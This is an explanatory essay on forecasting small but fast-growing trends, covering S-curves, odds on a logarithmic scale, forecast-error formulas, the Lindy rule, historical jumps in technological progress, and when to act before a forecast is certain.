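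For ordinary business data, by contrast, methods that let a trend fade gradually tended to do better than methods that extended it in full. This was a finding of the M3 forecasting competition, published in 2000, which tested 24 methods on 3,003 series of sales, prices and other figures, up to 18 months ahead. The best method had an average error of about 13 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for assuming no change apart from the seasons. A forecaster who assumed in 2010 that the trend in solar costs would fade would have underestimated how far they would fall, as nearly everyone else did.

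## How should a forecaster treat something small that is growing fast?

Early figures alone seldom show whether a trend will continue or fade, but five steps make the worst mistakes less likely.

1. Plot the quantity on a logarithmic scale, and plot its share as odds on another. Steady growth is a straight line on both charts. Comparing the two shows whether a rising share comes from the new thing's growth or its rival's decline.
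2. Check whether the growth rate is steady, falling or rising. Two products can have the same share and the same growth last year, yet reach half the market many years apart.
3. Ask what drives the growth. Subsidies and word of mouth can produce the same curve but stop for different reasons.
4. Look for a limit outside the growth data, such as the number of households, because early data seldom reveal it.
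5. Give weight to several curves, because the one that fits best so far may not fit for much longer.

### From 1 percent to half the market

Suppose a new product has 1 percent of a market, and its odds (its share divided by the rest of the market) doubled over the past year. The odds are now 1 to 99, so they must rise 99-fold to reach 1 to 1, which takes log₂(99), or about 6.6, doublings. If the odds keep doubling every year, the product will reach 50 percent in about 6.6 years.

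The forecast depends heavily on how the product grew in earlier years. Suppose it is four years old. If its odds doubled in each of the last three years, the forecast stands. But if they rose 5.3-fold, then 2.7-fold and then twofold, they have followed a power law, like the number of users of new phones, and the product will take another 23 years to reach half the market.

| Years from now | Share if the odds keep doubling | Share if the odds follow the power law |
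|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% |
| 6.6 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 17% |
| 23 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

On a logarithmic chart of the odds, the first history is a straight line and the second bends downwards. Real histories are seldom this regular. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that wind and solar power in individual countries grow erratically at first, then take off and accelerate only briefly. Two or three years of figures from the erratic phase are a poor guide to the later growth rate.

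The growth rate can also rise. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that all the relevant measures of performance improved faster than exponentially over a long enough period. The data were consistent with several explanations, including some in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. A long record can therefore help a forecaster spot acceleration, but not choose a formula for extrapolating it.

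Even when a trend is steady, growth varies from year to year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treated progress in 53 technologies as a random walk, in which each year's growth is an average rate plus a chance shock with a permanent effect. When they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what followed, the errors for many different technologies fitted a single distribution.

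In the simplest version, with independent shocks, the typical error h years ahead is

σ√(h + h²/m)

on a natural logarithmic scale. Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimated average. The h under the root comes from future shocks. The h²/m comes from the error in the average, which adds to the forecast's error every year. If σ is 0.3, a typical year multiplies the product's odds by between 1.5 and 2.7. With five past changes to go on, the forecast for year 6.6 is then typically wrong by a factor of about three in the odds, which puts the share anywhere from 24 to 76 percent.

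The trend may also break. If it has a 10 percent chance of breaking each year, the chance that it lasts 6.6 years is 0.9^6.6, or about one half.

| Chance of a break each year | Trend lasts until 10% share | Trend lasts until 50% share | Trend lasts until 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| 10% | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 46% | 23% | 11% |

The chances of the product ever reaching those shares are higher than these, because a break may only slow its growth. If the odds doubled every year for three years and every two years after that, the product would reach half the market in 10.3 years instead of 6.6.

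### What is driving it?

The 10 percent was an assumption, and to improve on it the forecaster has to know why people are adopting the product. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares five models of home solar adoption, fitted to 33 quarters of data and tested on the next five.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Decisions of households that look ahead | 16% |
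| Each household's changing chance of adopting | 22% |
| Decisions of households that look ahead only partly | 26% |
| Decisions of households that consider only the present | 43% |
| Bass model of total adoption | 47% |

The Bass model did badly because adoption was at an early stage and had not yet taken the S-shape that the equation fits. A model of household decisions also had to get the mechanism roughly right, since the version with short-sighted households did hardly better. A household that looks ahead may put off buying panels, much as fax buyers probably waited while prices were still falling. These results come from one data set and a 15-month test, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other products.

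Even when an S-curve fits the data well, a forecaster still needs to identify the mechanism behind the growth. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves should be treated as empirical regularities, and that careless use turns contested political processes into "stories of inevitability". *Forecasting* (2020) describes using such models afterwards to explain how a market responded to outside events.

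A limit on a product's market share affects when it reaches a given share, as well as its final share. Suppose long contracts prevent 40 percent of the market from ever switching to a new product, which leaves it a ceiling of 60 percent. The forecaster should then track the ratio of the share already won to the share still available. If the product starts with 1 percent of the market, that ratio is 1 to 59. If the ratio doubles every year, the product reaches half the whole market in 8.2 years, compared with 6.6 years if there were no limit. If the ceiling were 45 percent, the product would never reach half the market.

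### Several curves, one forecast

*Beyond S-curves* (2022) found that S-curves forecast most technologies about as accurately as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends patterns in past data. But for a minority of emerging technologies, the S-curves' percentage errors were around a hundred times larger. Something small and fast-growing is likely to belong to that minority, so an S-curve should not be the forecaster's only model.

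Adding a second curve helps only if its errors are likely to differ from the first's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests two of the cost formulas that Nagy and colleagues compared: Moore's law, which is based on time, and Wright's law, which is based on total production. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have removed little of the error.

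For the product with 1 percent of the market, a forecaster might give a weight of 50 percent to steady doubling, 30 percent to the power law and 20 percent to a ceiling below half the market, though these weights are a matter of judgement. Together they imply a 50 percent chance that the product reaches half the market within ten years and an 80 percent chance within 25. Combining the probabilities in this way is better than averaging the dates from the first two curves, which would give about 13 years. At that point the product would have 99 percent of the market under steady doubling or 25 percent under the power law.

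A range that reflects the forecaster's real uncertainty will often be wide. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) put solar energy in 2050 at between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, with 90 percent confidence. This is narrower than the range of 13,000 to 470,000 in Wagenvoort's other analysis, but its top is still 16 times its bottom. The forecast is still informative, because its median of about 85,000 is similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and they conclude that even the most aggressive of the official scenarios they examined are too pessimistic about solar.

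### How long does an unexplained trend last?

A forecaster who can't find the mechanism still knows roughly how old the trend is. Suppose the trend will last T years in total, and the forecaster comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life already over, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The chance of this is

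t ÷ (t + s)

A trend that has lasted t years has a one-half chance of lasting at least another t years. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay uses the same rule. A seven-year trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, so the chance that it ends sooner is about 22 percent, which matches his figure.

The figure depends on what "as long again" means. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that the phrase can describe the median remaining life or the mean, but not both. The formula above is for the median. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance of lasting is the square of the fraction in that formula, and a seven-year trend has a 40 percent chance of ending within two years.

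Ord also derives the rule without assuming a random moment. If a trend has a constant break rate k, its chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt), and its age tells the forecaster nothing about its future. But suppose k is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. The average chance of surviving to age t is then

(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

which is close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. Dividing the chance of reaching age t + s by the chance of reaching age t gives t/(t + s) again. The trend does not have to become sturdier as it ages, because a long life is evidence that its break rate was low from the start.

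The rule has done well in some tests. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who found it independently, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 Gott applied the rule to 44 plays running in New York, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within its 95 percent range. But that range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times its present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that means between about two months and 273 years.

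### Objections to the rule

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) describes testing Gott's confidence in his rule with a bet on dogs. Colleagues supplied the ages of 24 pet dogs, six of which were over ten years old. Under the rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would die before then. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. None of the six dogs lived to twice its listed age.

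Caves objects that the random-moment argument applies to something whose age is unknown. Once the forecaster learns the age, the forecast should depend on how long such things usually last, and people know a good deal about how long dogs live. Caves would use the rule only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

Growth trends usually have a limit. Suppose the share of households with a product has doubled every year for ten years and is now 1 percent. The rule that a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has would give an even chance of ten more doublings, which would put the product in 1,024 percent of households. Growth at that rate must end within seven years, however long it has lasted.

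Another problem is that the forecaster has to choose the start date. Astral Codex Ten calls the usual 2019 date for the current era of AI somewhat arbitrary and notes that AI has improved rapidly since at least 2017. Starting in 2017 lowers the estimated chance that the era ends within two years from 22 to 18 percent.

People also tend to notice trends that have already lasted a long time. Suppose trends last anywhere from zero to ten years, with every length equally likely, and newspapers report them when they are eight years old. Readers who followed the rule would expect about eight more years, but half of those trends would end within a year.

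This invalidates the random-moment derivation but not Ord's, which needs only an unknown break rate and a trend that has survived. Ord's derivation does, however, require that the break rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate certainly exceeds some minimum, the effect fades as the trend ages. Most growth eventually meets a limit, so a break rate near zero is hard to believe over long periods. The rule is most useful as a rough starting point for forecasting the next few years when no limit is in sight.

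### How often does progress jump?

A forecast made from a smooth curve will fail if progress suddenly jumps. The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how common such jumps are, to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for historical data on measures such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing. The search started from around ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions posted online (AI Impacts, 2019).

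They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a measure has been rising by two a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

| Largest jump | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 15 |
| At least 100 years and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 |

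Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, caused all the jumps in the last row. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Computer chess, particle accelerators and telecommunications capacity had no jumps of ten years or more.

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they call the result a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a similar figure from a separate list, with a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Both counts cover each technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in the next few years is much lower. AI Impacts puts the average at about 0.1 percent a year for the largest, clearest jumps, though some of its trends go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came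 after 1800.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which fitted the earlier warships better. Nearly all these trends measure performance or size, so they are weak evidence about how suddenly people adopt things.

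### Signs of a coming change

A jump in a trend often comes with a lasting change in its rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting (carried electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. This is the only sign here based on a systematic count, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. It also appears too late to help predict the jump itself.

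Some jumps come when a second quantity passes a threshold. Early aeroplanes were soon as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved gradually until they could fly that far in 1919, when the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. Missiles also had to pass a threshold, since an unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace therefore argues that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957. The mechanism is convincing in both cases, but two cases do not show how common it is.

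A forecaster can get a similar warning from a small, fast-growing part of a larger total. Web traffic was such a part before the burst in internet traffic. The figures are good, but this too is a single case.

The evidence for a price threshold is mixed. Many household products took off near round prices, but fax machines had already become much cheaper when their boom began. A low price probably makes takeoff more likely but doesn't determine when it happens.

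A common standard is an even weaker sign. The fax standard may have been necessary, but a forecaster who expected it to start a boom would have been years early. DVD sales are better evidence that a standard helps. They apparently slowed for a time after a company announced an incompatible rival, which suggests that settling on one standard removes a reason for buyers to wait.

The main example here of a legal opening is the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, at the start of the two-year burst. The burst had several other causes, so the date alone is weak evidence. To judge any of these three signs, a forecaster would need to count the standards, price cuts and new laws that did not lead to a boom.

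### When to act before the forecast is certain

Some decisions can't wait until the trend is clear. Ord says in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will begin to transform the world, because there isn't enough evidence to determine the date. A plan for an uncertain date has to compare the consequences of acting too early with those of acting too late.

If action costs C and prevents a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

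p × L > C

Suppose a company makes the old product in the worked example. Converting its factory costs $10 million and takes three years. If the new product reaches half the market before the factory is ready, the company loses $40 million. Converting is better than doing nothing if the chance of this loss exceeds 25 percent. With a 10 percent chance each year of a break that ends the threat, the chance of the loss is about 50 percent.

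The company can also wait. If the trend holds, the product will reach half the market in 6.6 years, so the company can safely start as late as 3.6 years from now, when the product's share will be about 11 percent. The trend has a 68 percent chance of lasting until then, and if it breaks first, the company saves its money.

| Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20 million |
| Convert now | $10 million |
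| Convert when the share reaches 4%, in about 2 years | $8.1 million |
| Convert when the share reaches 11%, in about 3.6 years | $6.8 million |

The last two figures assume that the product grows on schedule. Waiting until it reaches 11 percent saves an average of $3.2 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if it adds less than an 8 percent chance of a $40 million loss. With yearly shocks of the size assumed earlier, the chance of missing the deadline would be well above that, because any stretch of faster than average growth would make the company late. Starting at 4 percent gives up some of the saving but leaves 1.6 years to spare. If converting the factory took seven years instead of three, the company would have to decide immediately, while the new product still had 1 percent of the market.
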